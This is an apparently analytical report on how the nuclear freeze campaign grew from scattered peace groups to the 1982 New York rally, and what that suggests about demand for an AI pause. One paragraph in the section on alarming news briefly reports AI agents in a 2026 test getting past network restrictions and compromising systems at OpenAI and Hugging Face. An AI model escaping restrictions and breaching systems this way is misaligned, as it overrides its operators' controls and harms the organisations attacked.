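# The Nuclear Freeze Campaign's Rapid Rise and What It Says About Demand for an AI Pause

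## Two explanations for small protests: too few willing people or too little organizing

The nuclear freeze was a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed it in April 1980 in a four-page paper, the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". Twenty-six months later, on 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people rallied for disarmament in New York, and the freeze was their best-known demand.

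Since 2023 a much smaller movement has called for an AI pause, a halt to developing more powerful AI systems until agreed safety conditions are met, though proposals differ in scope. Its largest marches up to late November 2026 drew hundreds of people. On 21 November, more than three years after the protest group PauseAI began, its British branch led "hundreds" to Downing Street, according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). A February march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta drew more than 300.

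Protests for an AI pause may be small because few people want to march, or because a great many would but nobody has spent much on finding and asking them. Donors who believe that many people are willing have a reason to pay for organizers, while those who believe that few are would do better to spend on persuasion or to wait.

### Demand and organizing investment

Demand here means the number of people who would act for a cause if someone asked them and they could do so easily. Organizing investment means the money, paid staff and trained volunteers devoted to finding supporters, asking them and bringing them out. Turnout depends on both, so we can infer little about either from turnout alone. A crowd of 300 could reflect a demand of 500 people, most of whom came, or of half a million, almost none of whom heard about the march.

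A poll doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Telling a pollster that AI companies should slow down takes much less effort than spending a Saturday at a protest, and the answer doesn't show the issue's salience, meaning how much it matters to that person compared with rent, health care or immigration. A majority can therefore favor slowing down even if very few people would protest. Polls also don't measure investment in organizing, since the same 70 percent could agree in a country with a thousand paid organizers or in one with none.

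### Grievance and organization

Sociologists have argued over a general form of this question since the 1970s. The older view is that protest begins with a grievance. People feel deprived, threatened or wronged, come to share a belief about who is to blame and what would help, and then act. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, found this assumption in the three approaches that most influenced American sociologists at the time, those of Ted Gurr, of Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian, and of Neil Smelser. Besides poverty and injustice, *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) includes the "suddenly imposed" grievance, an unexpected threat to people's rights or circumstances, which is the kind that best fits nuclear weapons and AI. On this view, the freeze grew because a great many Americans became afraid of nuclear war, and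 AI protest is small because few people are afraid of AI in the same way.

This relies on fear, however, which may discourage protest. *Collective Action* (Klandermans, 2015) reports a study of migrants in which anger led people into protest and fear kept them out of it. Migrants who felt able to change things were angrier and less afraid. The result may not carry over to the prospect of extinction, which is very different from migrants' political complaints. If it does, frightening people is not enough, because they also need some reason to think that marching would achieve something.

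McCarthy and Zald proposed reversing the older view by explaining movements through differences in organization instead of discontent. Several studies had found little or no link between how deprived people were and whether they took part in collective action, and grievances seemed to McCarthy and Zald too common to explain something as rare as a movement. They were willing to assume, in Turner and Killian's words, that "there is always enough discontent in any society" to supply a movement's rank and file, provided that the movement is organized effectively and can draw on the power and resources of some established elite. Turner and Killian thought this assumption extreme. The approach became known as resource mobilization theory.

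Their example was Medicare, the American public health insurance for the elderly. The elderly had long needed money for medical care, but the senior citizens' groups that lobbied for it did not grow directly out of that need. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, organized them only after a bill was before Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that old people were not complaining.

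The theory also distinguishes adherents, the people and organizations that believe in a movement's goals, from constituents, those that give it money, time or facilities. Much of an organizer's job is turning adherents into constituents, because belief alone does not lead people to contribute. A nuclear treaty, like clean air, benefits people whether or not they campaigned for it, so each believer has a reason to leave the campaigning to others. The economist Mancur Olson had made this point, now known as the free-rider problem, in 1965.

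Organizing also depends on where the resources come from. McCarthy and Zald expected movement organizations to multiply as people gained spare time and money, because causes compete for both with entertainment, religion and ordinary politics. They expected the most growth where "conscience" adherents, who sympathize with a cause but don't stand to gain from it, have a lot to give. So a cause with many supporters may have hardly any organization if none of them is rich and no rich outsider takes an interest.

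The argument's weakness is that it takes discontent as given, so it cannot show that discontent does not matter. Discontent may vary a great deal between countries, or between 1978 and 1982. McCarthy and Zald called theirs a partial theory, held some things constant to study others, and drew most of their cases from American organizations of the left. In the notes to *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, a graduate reading list from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the sociologist Pamela Oliver calls some of the 1977 hypotheses clearly wrong and others quite useful, which seems about right.

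Later writers split the theory into two versions, and the difference matters for the freeze. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, elite sponsors from outside take the leading role in one version, providing money, organization and strategy. In the other, the grassroots supply the critical resources themselves. Those resources can include what this report calls inherited organizations, which are groups, churches and networks that people built for earlier causes and that a new campaign can use without paying to create them. A campaign with many of them may look spontaneous and cheap to someone who reads only its financial accounts.

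The sociologist David Meyer offers a third explanation, specific to nuclear protest, in *How to Save the World*. Some activists are always working on nuclear weapons, he writes, but the public joins them only occasionally. He attributes the peaks to persistent organizing combined with shifts in politics and policy, and he gives those shifts more weight than any new tactics. Experts who disagree about weapons usually trust officials to hear them. When that trust fails, those on the losing side take their case to the public. Protest subsides once institutions appear able to manage the problem again, whether or not they have solved it. On Meyer's account, a movement can have willing supporters and competent organizers and still stay small until politics or policy shifts.

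### From agreeing to attending

Resource mobilization theory says that adherents must become constituents. The Dutch social psychologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema worked out in 1987 how this happens, or fails to happen, for a single demonstration. They divided the passage from opinion to attendance into four steps:

1. A person sympathizes with the cause.
2. Someone reaches that person with a call to take part, so that he or she knows about the event.
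3. The person wants to go.
4. The person overcomes whatever stands in the way, such as work or illness, and goes.

People drop out at every step. Klandermans and Oegema applied the scheme to a large 1983 Dutch demonstration against the deployment of American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. They asked a sample of the population for their views on the missiles and found out who took part. According to *Micromobilization*, a university teaching chapter on how individuals join movements, 74 percent of the sample opposed the missiles and 4 percent marched. About 95 percent of the people who agreed with the demonstrators therefore dropped out during the three steps after sympathy.

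The Dutch turnout of 4 percent of the population for a single event was exceptional. Klandermans notes that even mass mobilization rarely involves more than a few percent of a population. In surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, only 6 to 7 percent of people reported having joined any lawful demonstration in the previous year. In Britain today, 4 percent would be well over two million people. The Dutch ratio of marchers to sympathizers therefore describes a strong campaign in a small country, and multiplying it by a poll result is not a sound way to estimate how many people would march for an AI pause.

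The marchers differed from sympathizers who stayed at home in four ways. They had been in contact with the peace movement, they knew other people who meant to go, and nothing kept them at home on the day. They also expected the demonstration to push the Dutch government to work against the arms race, though not to stop the missiles. Friends, relatives and neighbours had more influence on who intended to go than formal contact from a peace organization did. This makes turnout hard to buy, because money can pay for leaflets and staff but not for a neighbour's invitation. A campaign that can work through existing congregations or union branches gets thousands of such invitations at once.

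A later Dutch study shows that many willing people can drop out at the last two steps even when the action is easy. In 1994 Oegema and Klandermans published an analysis of a petition against the same missiles. Of the people who had said they would sign, 18.2 percent changed their minds within several months, and 14.8 percent of the rest still failed to sign. In total, about three in ten people who had intended to sign did not. Weak commitment and a lack of other supporters around them were part of the reason.

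The best evidence in the same chapter on the second step, being asked, comes from Pennsylvania. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, residents formed an organization to keep the plant shut and monitor the clean-up. Edward Walsh and Rex Warland found that only 13 percent of residents who agreed with these goals took part in its activities. Of the remaining 87 percent, 26 percent did not know the organization existed and another 8 percent said nobody had invited them. Others cited family commitments (18 percent), a dislike of joining groups (9 percent) or economic pressures (7 percent).

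So about a third of the free riders had not been asked. If the organization had reached all of them, and they had joined at the same rate as the people it did reach, participation would have risen from 13 percent to about 18 percent. That is a real gain, but much less than the organizing explanation might lead one to hope for. The true gain might have been smaller still, because the figures rely on people's own reasons for not acting, and "I never heard of it" is a more comfortable answer than "I could not be bothered". But an organization with more staff might also have won over some of those who cited family or money, by offering them something easier to do.

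In terms of the four steps, demand consists of the people who would be motivated to take part (step three) if someone reached them (step two) and removed the barriers in their way (step four). Investment in organizing works mainly on steps two and four, but motivation can change too, so the two explanations can't be cleanly separated. Klandermans points out that people who expect a small crowd see little use in joining it and stay home, which keeps the crowd small. A march of 300 may therefore reduce demand for the next one, and a campaign that can promise a big crowd may create some of the willingness it seems only to draw on.

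### What each explanation predicts

The easiest evidence to check is the order of events. McCarthy and Zald argue that organizations must control resources before action is possible, so if protests are small for lack of organizing, money, staff or borrowed networks should arrive before the crowds. If they are small for lack of willing people, the crowds should grow first, and donors should follow once there is something to fund.

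Inherited organizations complicate this test. Early civil rights groups such as the NAACP could not mount mass protest because they lacked a mass base among black Americans. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 had one because local clergy led it and recruited people through their churches, whose finance committees collected money for the movement. A historian looking for grants before the boycott would find little and might wrongly conclude that the protest grew from feeling alone, when it drew on decades of organization. Late money is therefore evidence against the outside-sponsor version of resource mobilization but not against the grassroots version. Early money is also ambiguous, since donors may back a cause because they can see that it is about to grow. Only a movement that grew quickly with neither money nor existing organizations behind it would be strong evidence against the organizing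 explanation.

Alarming news offers another test of the two explanations. If protest depends mainly on grievance, a frightening event should bring out more people soon afterwards, even where nobody is organizing. If organizing is what is missing, the event should create more sympathizers but barely change turnout, except where a group is ready to ask them to take part. Three Mile Island fits neither prediction neatly, because the accident did lead to a new organization, but most people who agreed with it stayed away. AI had a comparable shock in July 2026, when AI agents in a test got past network restrictions and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* lists this episode among the events preceding the November march. On Meyer's view, it matters whether such a shock divides experts and officials, because alarm should fade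 if the authorities seem able to handle the problem.

The two explanations also predict different returns on extra spending. If many willing people have never been invited, each additional organizer should bring in new marchers at a fairly steady rate until they have all been asked. If few people are willing, the return should be poor almost from the start, because staff will be contacting sympathizers who support the cause but won't march. The most direct measure is the share of invited people who come, which a campaign could record cheaply.

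Even this figure could mislead in either direction. Klandermans observes that organizers recruit first among people they know. Those people are likely to be the keenest, so a good result from the first hundred invitations overstates what the next ten thousand would bring. But a large expected crowd can also draw people in, so spending that achieves nothing at 300 marchers might begin to work at 30,000, when friends of the undecided are already going. A small trial with a disappointing result would not rule that out, and only a campaign that invited people on a large scale could.

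## From scattered peace groups to one proposal, 1977–1980

By 1979 the United States already had a small peace movement to which Forsberg could propose a freeze. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987* (1987), she estimated that it had 40 or 50 national groups and a few hundred local chapters, and thought it was "really at a nadir". She said a local group had ten or twenty members at the height of the freeze campaign. If the earlier chapters were about that size, and "a few hundred" means roughly 300, then between 3,000 and 6,000 Americans were doing regular local work for peace before the freeze. This estimate is crude and leaves out people who only read a newsletter.

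### The groups Forsberg could draw on

The three national groups that mattered most to the freeze were religious. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, had done relief and peace work since the First World War. The Fellowship of Reconciliation, a pacifist group, was about as old. Clergy who opposed the Vietnam War had started Clergy and Laity Concerned in the 1960s. All three backed Mobilization for Survival, a coalition against nuclear weapons and nuclear power founded in 1977, whose annual meeting in December 1979 drew about 600 people. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, names these organizations but doesn't give their staff or membership, so the attendance at that meeting is the closest thing to a headcount.

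SANE, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, campaigned against nuclear testing in the late 1950s and early 1960s. According to the International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s*, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and then the Vietnam War weakened the campaign. The treaty moved tests underground, which kept fallout from new tests out of the milk supply, so the mothers who had protested with baby carriages had less reason to protest. The superpowers kept designing and testing weapons. The decline in protest fits David Meyer's view that protest subsides once institutions appear able to manage a problem. SANE was not among the groups that published the Call, but it later helped organize the June 12 rally.

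The newest groups were local ones that opposed nuclear power plants, and they multiplied in the late 1970s. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and a leak at the Indian Point plant in New York State in 1980, environmentalists and peace activists found that they could work together. A rally in New York in May 1978, timed for a United Nations special session on disarmament, went well enough to persuade activists that people would still demonstrate for the cause. In 1979 a group calling itself the Manhattan Project protested on Wall Street on the anniversary of the 1929 stock market crash, blaming corporations for funding the arms race.

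So a new proposal could travel on mailing lists, newsletters, chapter meetings and a yearly conference that other causes had paid for.

### Earlier calls for a halt

The idea of stopping the arms race was older than Forsberg's proposal. In the 1960s the United States offered the Soviet Union a partial freeze on the number of missiles and bombers, but the Soviet government refused because it was behind. In a nonbinding 1970 resolution, the Senate asked both superpowers to suspend new strategic weapons while they negotiated. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scientists' Declaration on the Nuclear Arms Race* urged the United States to halt its underground tests and complained that the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) had set very high ceilings on missiles and bombers without stopping the race to improve them.

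The religious groups wanted something stronger. By 1979 the American Friends Service Committee, Clergy and Laity Concerned, the Fellowship of Reconciliation and Mobilization for Survival were all promoting a unilateral U.S. moratorium on producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

Forsberg thought peace groups had so little support partly because they made demands on only one side, which put people off. She also thought the public was confused, because some groups wanted to cancel a single weapon while others wanted total disarmament. The first goal seemed too small to care about and the second seemed utopian, so neither moved many people to act. She believed, too, that Americans had tired of self-criticism after Vietnam and had little patience with criticism of the military from about 1974 to 1979.

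It is hard to tell how much the one-sided demand and the national mood each held the peace groups back. If the demand was the main obstacle, a two-sided campaign should have done well at any point in the 1970s, whereas if it was the mood, even a well-designed proposal would have failed in 1976. Nobody ran a popular campaign for a two-sided halt in those years, and the demand changed at about the same time as the mood, so there is no direct test.

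The SALT II treaty, which came before the Senate in the summer of 1979, made matters worse for the peace groups. It would have capped strategic weapons, but at high levels. Randy Kehler, a former schoolteacher and antiwar activist, worked at a community peace center in western Massachusetts. He says in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that activists hated to oppose the treaty because it would be some progress, but so little that it might fool people into thinking there had been more.

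Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator from Oregon, introduced an amendment to the treaty under which both countries would halt all testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and allow each other to verify it. He called it a moratorium, but in substance it was already the freeze. As Kehler understood it, Hatfield had taken the idea largely from advisers in the Sojourners community, a Christian group in Washington whose members attended prayer breakfasts with him. They had been discussing it for a couple of years with Forsberg, Pam Solo and other peace activists. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter withdrew the treaty in January 1980, and the Senate never voted on it or the amendment.

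A National Academies study of arms control reports that the comprehensive freeze is generally attributed to Forsberg. The attribution is fair for the popular proposal, but by the end of 1979 a small circle of activists, churchgoers and Senate staff already had the idea.

### One demand for both sides

Forsberg entered arms control by accident in 1968, when she was living in Stockholm with her Swedish husband and took a temporary job as a typist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. She was astonished to find from what she typed that everything one needed to know about the arms race was public, yet there was little serious effort to reverse it. According to *Calling to Halt*, a history of the campaign, she learned that talks on a test ban had broken down when the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Russians would accept only three, and she wondered why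 they had not settled on five. She later went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a doctorate in military policy and arms control. Evangelista and Crawford write in *Randall Forsberg and the Path to Peace* that for her "information and argument were power". Instead of taking a government job, she decided to learn as much as officials knew and teach it to activists and journalists.

She had been speaking to peace groups since 1975. By mid-1979 she was urging them to unite behind a nuclear freeze and an end to military intervention abroad. That year she also travelled to the Soviet Union with a delegation from the American Friends Service Committee, which wanted to find out whether its moratorium was feasible there. Afterwards she reworked the idea to appeal to mainstream Americans.

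In December 1979 she gave a ten-minute speech to the Mobilization for Survival meeting. She had dropped the issue of intervention from her proposal and kept the freeze. She told the small groups in the room that they could create a national movement if they all united behind one demand. It should be moderate, covering more than one weapon but stopping short of complete disarmament, and it should bind the Soviet Union as well as the United States. Her listeners already wanted an American moratorium. Wittner reports that, as she recalled it, she told them that if they made it two-sided, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you."

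Forsberg also argued that hearing only about the effects of nuclear weapons and the size of the stockpiles left people depressed and hopeless, while hearing about a concrete first step along with the danger gave them something to work for. Klandermans's findings on fear among migrants are consistent with this. Forsberg chose the content of her proposal partly to turn worried people into activists. She told *Time* in *Thinking About The Unthinkable* (1982) that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people."

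Leaders of the peace groups asked Forsberg to put her proposal in writing. She began drafting the Call in late December 1979 and circulated it among leading activists. Some suggested changes and some endorsed it. In April 1980 four organizations published it together: the American Friends Service Committee, Clergy and Laity Concerned, the Fellowship of Reconciliation and Forsberg's new Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies.

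In April 1980 the Call had the support of three religious peace groups, one new research institute and some individual activists. Much better-known people signed later. *Calling to Halt* lists the former secretary of defense Clark Clifford, the former CIA director William Colby, the diplomat George Kennan, the chemist Linus Pauling and the astronomer Carl Sagan among those who endorsed the Call "quickly" after publication, but gives no dates.

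Distribution relied almost entirely on existing organizations. Forsberg and her partners asked the 40 or 50 national groups to reprint the Call in their newsletters or mail it to their chapters. The four-page Call ended by asking local activists to seek endorsements from their town councils, garden clubs, Kiwanis clubs and school boards. By December 1980 the groups had given out several hundred thousand copies. Even 300,000 copies would be about a thousand for each local chapter, or 50 to 100 for each active member if the earlier guess at the number of active members is right. A new organization without its own mailing lists could hardly have done this in eight months.

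Forsberg also wrote a strategic plan for 1980 to 1984 with the peace activist George Sommaripa. The movement would first win over the peace organizations, then the major interest groups. It would next run a broad public education campaign, and take the freeze into electoral politics only at the end.

### What the Call asked for

Forsberg's freeze covered nuclear weapons, missiles, and "new aircraft designed primarily to deliver nuclear weapons." The two countries could keep their existing weapons and bombers but could not add to them or replace them with better ones. She called this "an essential, verifiable first step" toward lessening the risk of war and reducing the arsenals.

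She argued for a freeze on the grounds that the two countries already had more than 50,000 nuclear weapons between them, enough to destroy every city in the northern hemisphere in half an hour, and planned to build 20,000 more. She thought the new missiles and aircraft that would come with these warheads would make war more likely, because each side would have to keep its forces ready to fire at a moment's notice. This contradicted the theory of deterrence as American governments had practised it for three decades, which held that more and better weapons made an attack less likely. She also described what the money saved could buy at home. Under her proposal, reductions and agreements with other nuclear countries would follow the freeze.

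Forsberg grouped the measures by how easily each government could check on the other. She thought satellites and other national means could confirm a halt to tests, missiles and new aircraft with high confidence. She admitted that a halt to making warheads, and the enriched uranium and plutonium that go into them, would be harder to confirm, but she included it because countries that had stopped building missiles and aircraft would have little use for more warheads. International inspectors could also visit the factories, as they already did in countries without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A complete halt is easier to check than a ceiling in one respect, since any new missile on a test range is a violation and nobody has to count the rest.

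The proposal called for both countries to stop at once, which answered the most obvious objection, that a halt would leave the Soviet Union free to get ahead. Kehler saw the value of this as soon as he heard of it. He could imagine asking a neighbour what she thought of the idea, and he believed that even people who profoundly distrusted the Soviet government would find it hard to argue against. Later polling supports him, though majority support depended on people believing that the two sides were about equal. According to *Calling to Halt*, a New York Times/CBS poll found 72 percent in favor of a freeze, but the figures roughly reversed when the question described a freeze that locked in a Soviet advantage.

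### Doubts about the freeze

Forsberg's critics disputed that belief. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), the fullest statement of their case, argued that the Soviet Union had a definite lead, having deployed at least nineteen new or upgraded types of strategic missile since 1971 against three for the United States. It concluded that a freeze would make reductions less likely, since Soviet leaders would have no reason to trade away superior weapons for inferior ones. Forsberg assumed rough parity and concluded instead that stopping at an equal level would make it easier for both sides to reduce. A count of new missile types doesn't settle who was ahead, because it leaves out how many of each type a country has, how many warheads they carry and how much older equipment remains in service.

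The same paper called verification "highly difficult, if not impossible." Specialists friendlier to arms control took the problem seriously but did not give up on it. In 1981 the Federation of American Scientists, a group that lobbied for arms control, discussed the "rising popular interest in a freeze" together with a method for reducing weapons. In its September newsletter the next year, the Federation of American Scientists (1982) assessed how well American intelligence could monitor each part of a freeze. The editors pointed out that Soviet planners did not know the full extent of American monitoring, which would make cheating risky even where verification was weak. They also asked arms control specialists to think through what could and could not be done with so much public support for a demand that experts had not written.

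Peace activists worried instead that the freeze asked for too little. Kehler told WGBH that some people outside the campaign always considered the idea a form of co-optation that would absorb the movement's energy and leave the system as it was. A halt would leave all 50,000 weapons in place. Groups that had been calling for an American moratorium also had to give up the principle that their own country should stop first. They accepted this because Forsberg predicted that a majority would agree with them.

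### The November 1980 vote in western Massachusetts

The first test of that prediction came sooner than Forsberg planned, and it began before the Call existed. Kehler had heard of Hatfield's amendment in the fall of 1979. In January 1980 he and others at the Traprock Peace Center began collecting signatures to put a question on the November ballot. Massachusetts allowed citizens to put nonbinding advisory questions to the voters. The question concerned a mutual U.S.-Soviet halt to the nuclear arms race, which its drafters still called a moratorium.

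Wittner's account is slightly different. He writes that enthusiasts "jumped the gun" by putting the freeze on the ballot, to the dismay of the movement's leaders, and that Kehler, Frances Crowe and other local activists then worked to avoid losing. The dismay is plausible, since the national plan left electoral politics until last. But if Kehler's dates are right, the signature drive began three months before the Call came out, so its organizers could hardly have been running ahead of a strategy they had not yet seen. Kehler recalls that the two efforts joined naturally in the spring, as activists in western Massachusetts tested the idea locally while Forsberg prepared a national campaign.

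The volunteers collected signatures at supermarkets and shopping centers. Through the summer and fall they held house meetings, study groups, rallies and film showings, gave presentations in schools, ran television spots and knocked on doors. Kehler found that people could easily turn away a stranger who wanted to discuss the arms race, but they usually talked to one who said the issue would be on their ballot in November. Voting on it also took little effort, since anyone already voting for president needed only to mark one more box.

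Neither Kehler nor Wittner gives the number of volunteers or the cost of the drive, so it is unclear exactly how much work it took to win a majority. The one early budget Kehler remembers, about $40,000, was for the first year of the national campaign. The drive evidently took considerable work, since it covered about 62 cities and towns over ten months, and the organizers had the support of an established local peace center.

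The freeze won, though accounts of the result differ:

| Account | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Time | 59 percent to 41 percent, in three state senate districts |
| *Calling to Halt* | 3 to 2, in three state senate districts |
| Wittner | Majorities in 59 of the 62 towns that voted |
| Kehler, speaking to WGBH | About 2 to 1 |

Most of these figures are consistent but measure different things. The vote was held in three senate districts, which contained the 62 cities and towns. The freeze won 59 percent of all votes in the districts, or about 3 to 2. It also won a majority in 59 of the 62 cities and towns, or 95 percent of them, and the matching 59s are a coincidence. A proposal can carry almost every town with 59 percent of the vote if its support is spread evenly, as seems to have happened here. Only Kehler's ratio of 2 to 1 doesn't fit, because it would mean 67 percent. He was speaking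 years later, and the contemporary figure is the better one.

Kehler also said that Reagan had won a majority of the area's cities and towns on the same day. That is at least 32 of the 62, and the freeze lost in only three, so at least 29 must have voted for both Reagan and the freeze.

This doesn't show that many individual voters did the same. Reagan carried Massachusetts that year with about 42 percent in a three-way race. If his share in these districts was similar, nearly all of the 59 percent who backed the freeze could have voted for Carter or the independent John Anderson. Better evidence comes from Colrain, a small town where Kehler thought Reagan and the freeze had each won by close to 2 to 1. If that is right, and the same people answered both questions, at least a third of the town's voters must have chosen both. But the Colrain figures come from Kehler's memory, and he overstated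 the regional result.

Kehler thought people did not connect the two choices because they voted for Reagan as a strong new leader to replace a discredited one, without considering nuclear arms policy. Forsberg thought they voted for Reagan to express national pride but saw no need to prove it with an arms race.

Hardly anyone campaigned against the freeze. Reporters told the organizers that they couldn't find local people willing to argue against it. So the result shows that the proposal could win a majority after ten months of persuasion with almost no opposition. It is weaker evidence of how many people would have done anything harder than vote.

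The Call had so far made little impression outside the peace movement. Time reported that it "attracted scant attention" on publication and began to draw wide support only after the Massachusetts vote. Forsberg remembered it spreading "like wildfire" in the same months, but she meant within what was then a tiny movement. Peace groups could send several hundred thousand copies through their mailing lists without any newspaper covering it.

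The major news outlets weren't interested in the vote either. Kehler stayed on the phone until three in the morning after election night, calling all of them, and they told him it was no story. The Nation was the only national magazine to report it, though a few peace and religious journals did too. Activists read these publications, and some concluded, as Kehler had hoped, that Reagan's victory was not a mandate for more nuclear weapons. In southern California, Nick Seidita heard the news and decided that if Massachusetts could put the freeze on the ballot, California could too.

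## From the first national conference to the New York rally, 1981–1982

In March 1981, four months after the vote in western Massachusetts, supporters of the freeze held their first national conference at Georgetown University in Washington. They agreed on the demand but not on its purpose. Some delegates wanted a freeze because they thought it was good arms control. Others, including Forsberg, hoped that winning it would open a wider argument about militarism, and some of them also wanted the campaign to attack American intervention in poorer countries. *Calling to Halt* reports that the conference chose to campaign on the freeze alone, because a broader attack on American policy would put off people who had never protested before. Despite her wider hopes, Forsberg wanted the movement to be "very middle class."

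The delegates adopted a four-phase plan to show that the idea could attract support, build that support around the country, use it to force a national debate, and then make the freeze government policy. *The SDI* (Santese, 2023), a study of the movement and Reagan's missile-defense program, found that the delegates expected Washington's response to depend mainly on how much of the public was behind them.

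The organizers chose Randy Kehler as national coordinator. He had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, but he was also clean-cut and good at finding consensus. Several East Coast peace groups offered to house the campaign, but the organizers chose St. Louis because they wanted the movement to look Midwestern. According to Time, the St. Louis office was founded in December 1981. If that is right, the campaign had no national office of its own for about nine months after the conference.

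Activity grew during those months, though other groups organized much of it. A one-day conference on the arms race at Harvard drew 1,000 people in May 1981, and its organizers held another on Veterans Day. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Give Peace a Chance* (1981), 2,000 people came to the November event, one of 150 at colleges in 42 states. The organizers put total attendance at more than 100,000 and called for multinational arms reductions rather than the freeze itself. The national press still saw little significance in this activity. Santese cites a Washington Post writer who recognized that arms control was returning as a political issue but thought that only Europe had a mass movement.

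### Town meetings and ballot questions

In much of New England, town residents meet each March to vote on the budget and other business. In a memoir published by the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a New England organizer recalls that David McCauley, the group's Vermont coordinator, proposed using these meetings for the freeze campaign. At a regional gathering, McCauley presented a chart on newsprint and promised that 15 Vermont towns would vote for the freeze in 1981 and 175 in 1982. His plan included a peace walk from Washington to Moscow, two tiny places in Vermont.

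The memoir gives the results as 17 towns in 1981 and 177 in 1982. *Calling to Halt* counts 16 towns in 1981, across Vermont and New Hampshire, and both it and Wittner give 159 of 180 Vermont towns in March 1982. The lower figures are safer. The organizer's numbers beat the promise by exactly two in both years, which suggests the story may have grown in retelling, and he also places Gorbachev's call for disarmament before the freeze reached Congress, about three years too early. Vermont has nearly 250 towns and cities, so 180 is probably the number that voted on the question. On the lower count, 88 percent of those towns approved it, and the number of Vermont towns in favor had risen about tenfold in a year.

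Town meetings suited volunteers because the job was small. They collected signatures to put the freeze on the agenda, talked to people they mostly knew, and needed a majority of those in the hall on a fixed date. In Cornwall the item came between a new furnace for the firehouse and land for a parking lot. In Northfield the freeze lost by one vote, so a volunteer who had brought two more friends could have changed the result, which is rarely true of someone writing to a senator. A win also gave the next town an example to copy, as the Massachusetts vote had done for Vermont.

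Some residents thought a town meeting should not take up nuclear strategy. A retired army colonel in Vermont called it "pretty silly" for townspeople to advise the country on foreign policy, though he admitted the freeze was appealing. These objections may have helped the organizers, since an argument about whether ordinary people should have a say gets more attention than a unanimous vote.

The same method worked on city councils, county boards and state legislatures, and activists also took resolutions to organizations they already belonged to. Time published the first national tally on 29 March 1982, in an article reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement*. Facing South (1982), a Southern magazine, published a second for that September, and Wittner gives one for November 1983.

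| Date | Town meetings | City councils | County councils | State legislatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1982 (Time) | 257, all in New England | 31 | no figure | 6 |
| September 1982 (Facing South) | 446 | 276 | 56 | 17 |
| November 1983 (Wittner) | no figure | more than 370 | 71 | 23, in one or both houses |

City council endorsements rose almost ninefold between March and September 1982, then by about a third over the next fourteen months. Town meetings endorsed the freeze first, while the national press was paying it little attention, and most of the councils followed once it was national news. The tallies measure how many places activists reached rather than how many supporters they had, since a council can endorse a resolution with five votes. The movement's leaders worried that their support was "a mile wide and an inch deep."

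Volunteers also adapted their argument to local concerns. In Lincoln, Nebraska, they told farmers that Reagan was paying for weapons by cutting agricultural programs. The West Virginia campaign published an alternative budget that linked the state's unemployment to military spending. Eight city councils in South Dakota had backed the freeze by March 1982, although the state had 150 missile sites and a large military payroll.

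Statewide ballot questions took far more work. In California, Nick Seidita and his wife Jo learned that state law did not allow a question about national policy. A lawyer friend helped them redraft it so that the governor would have to write to the president if a majority voted yes. They needed a little over 300,000 signatures, and the campaign collected more than 700,000. Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman who helped lead the campaign, had the drafters add an assurance that the United States would verify Soviet compliance and delete a passage about moving the savings to social programs. Polls suggested that the passage would lose them close to 10 percent of the vote.

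In March 1982 the campaign's own St. Louis office estimated that 20,000 volunteers were working for the freeze. Even half that many would be more than the 3,000 to 6,000 people who did regular local peace work before the freeze, according to the earlier rough estimate. Wittner reports that by the middle of the year the campaign was established in three-quarters of congressional districts, or about 325 of the 435.

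Organizing by district put pressure on particular members of Congress. Southern Changes' *The Freeze Down South* reports that only one of West Virginia's four representatives voted for the freeze in 1982. Activists with chapters in twelve towns worked to replace the others, and the state elected three new congressmen that November. The activists' coordinator attributed their influence on the delegation to organizing by district and an endorsement from the state legislature. West Virginia was in a deep economic slump that year, so the freeze was certainly not the only reason voters wanted new representatives.

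### Congress and Ground Zero Week

Edward Markey, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, introduced a freeze resolution in the House in February 1982. On 10 March, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a matching one in the Senate. It called on the two superpowers to pursue "a complete halt to the nuclear arms race," decide when and how to carry out a verifiable freeze, and then negotiate major reductions. The resolution was nonbinding and, unlike Forsberg's demand for an immediate stop, left the timing and method open.

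Within three weeks the resolution had the support of 22 senators and 150 representatives. But on 1 April the New York Times reported on a rival proposal from Senators John Warner and Henry Jackson, backed by 56 other senators. It would have delayed a freeze until the United States had caught up with the Soviet Union or the two sides had agreed on substantial reductions. Such proposals let senators appear to be acting against nuclear war while still voting for every new missile, and freeze activists called them the "phony freeze."

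Santese argues that the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution ended the press's indifference and forced the White House to respond. Vermont's towns had already voted by then, so reporters had a popular movement to describe as well as two famous senators. But Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a study based on Reagan's presidential papers, cites a Newsweek poll from that March in which 60 percent of people favored a freeze and 43 percent did not know about the campaign. In terms of Klandermans and Oegema's four steps, the campaign had plenty of sympathizers but had not yet asked much of the country to do anything.

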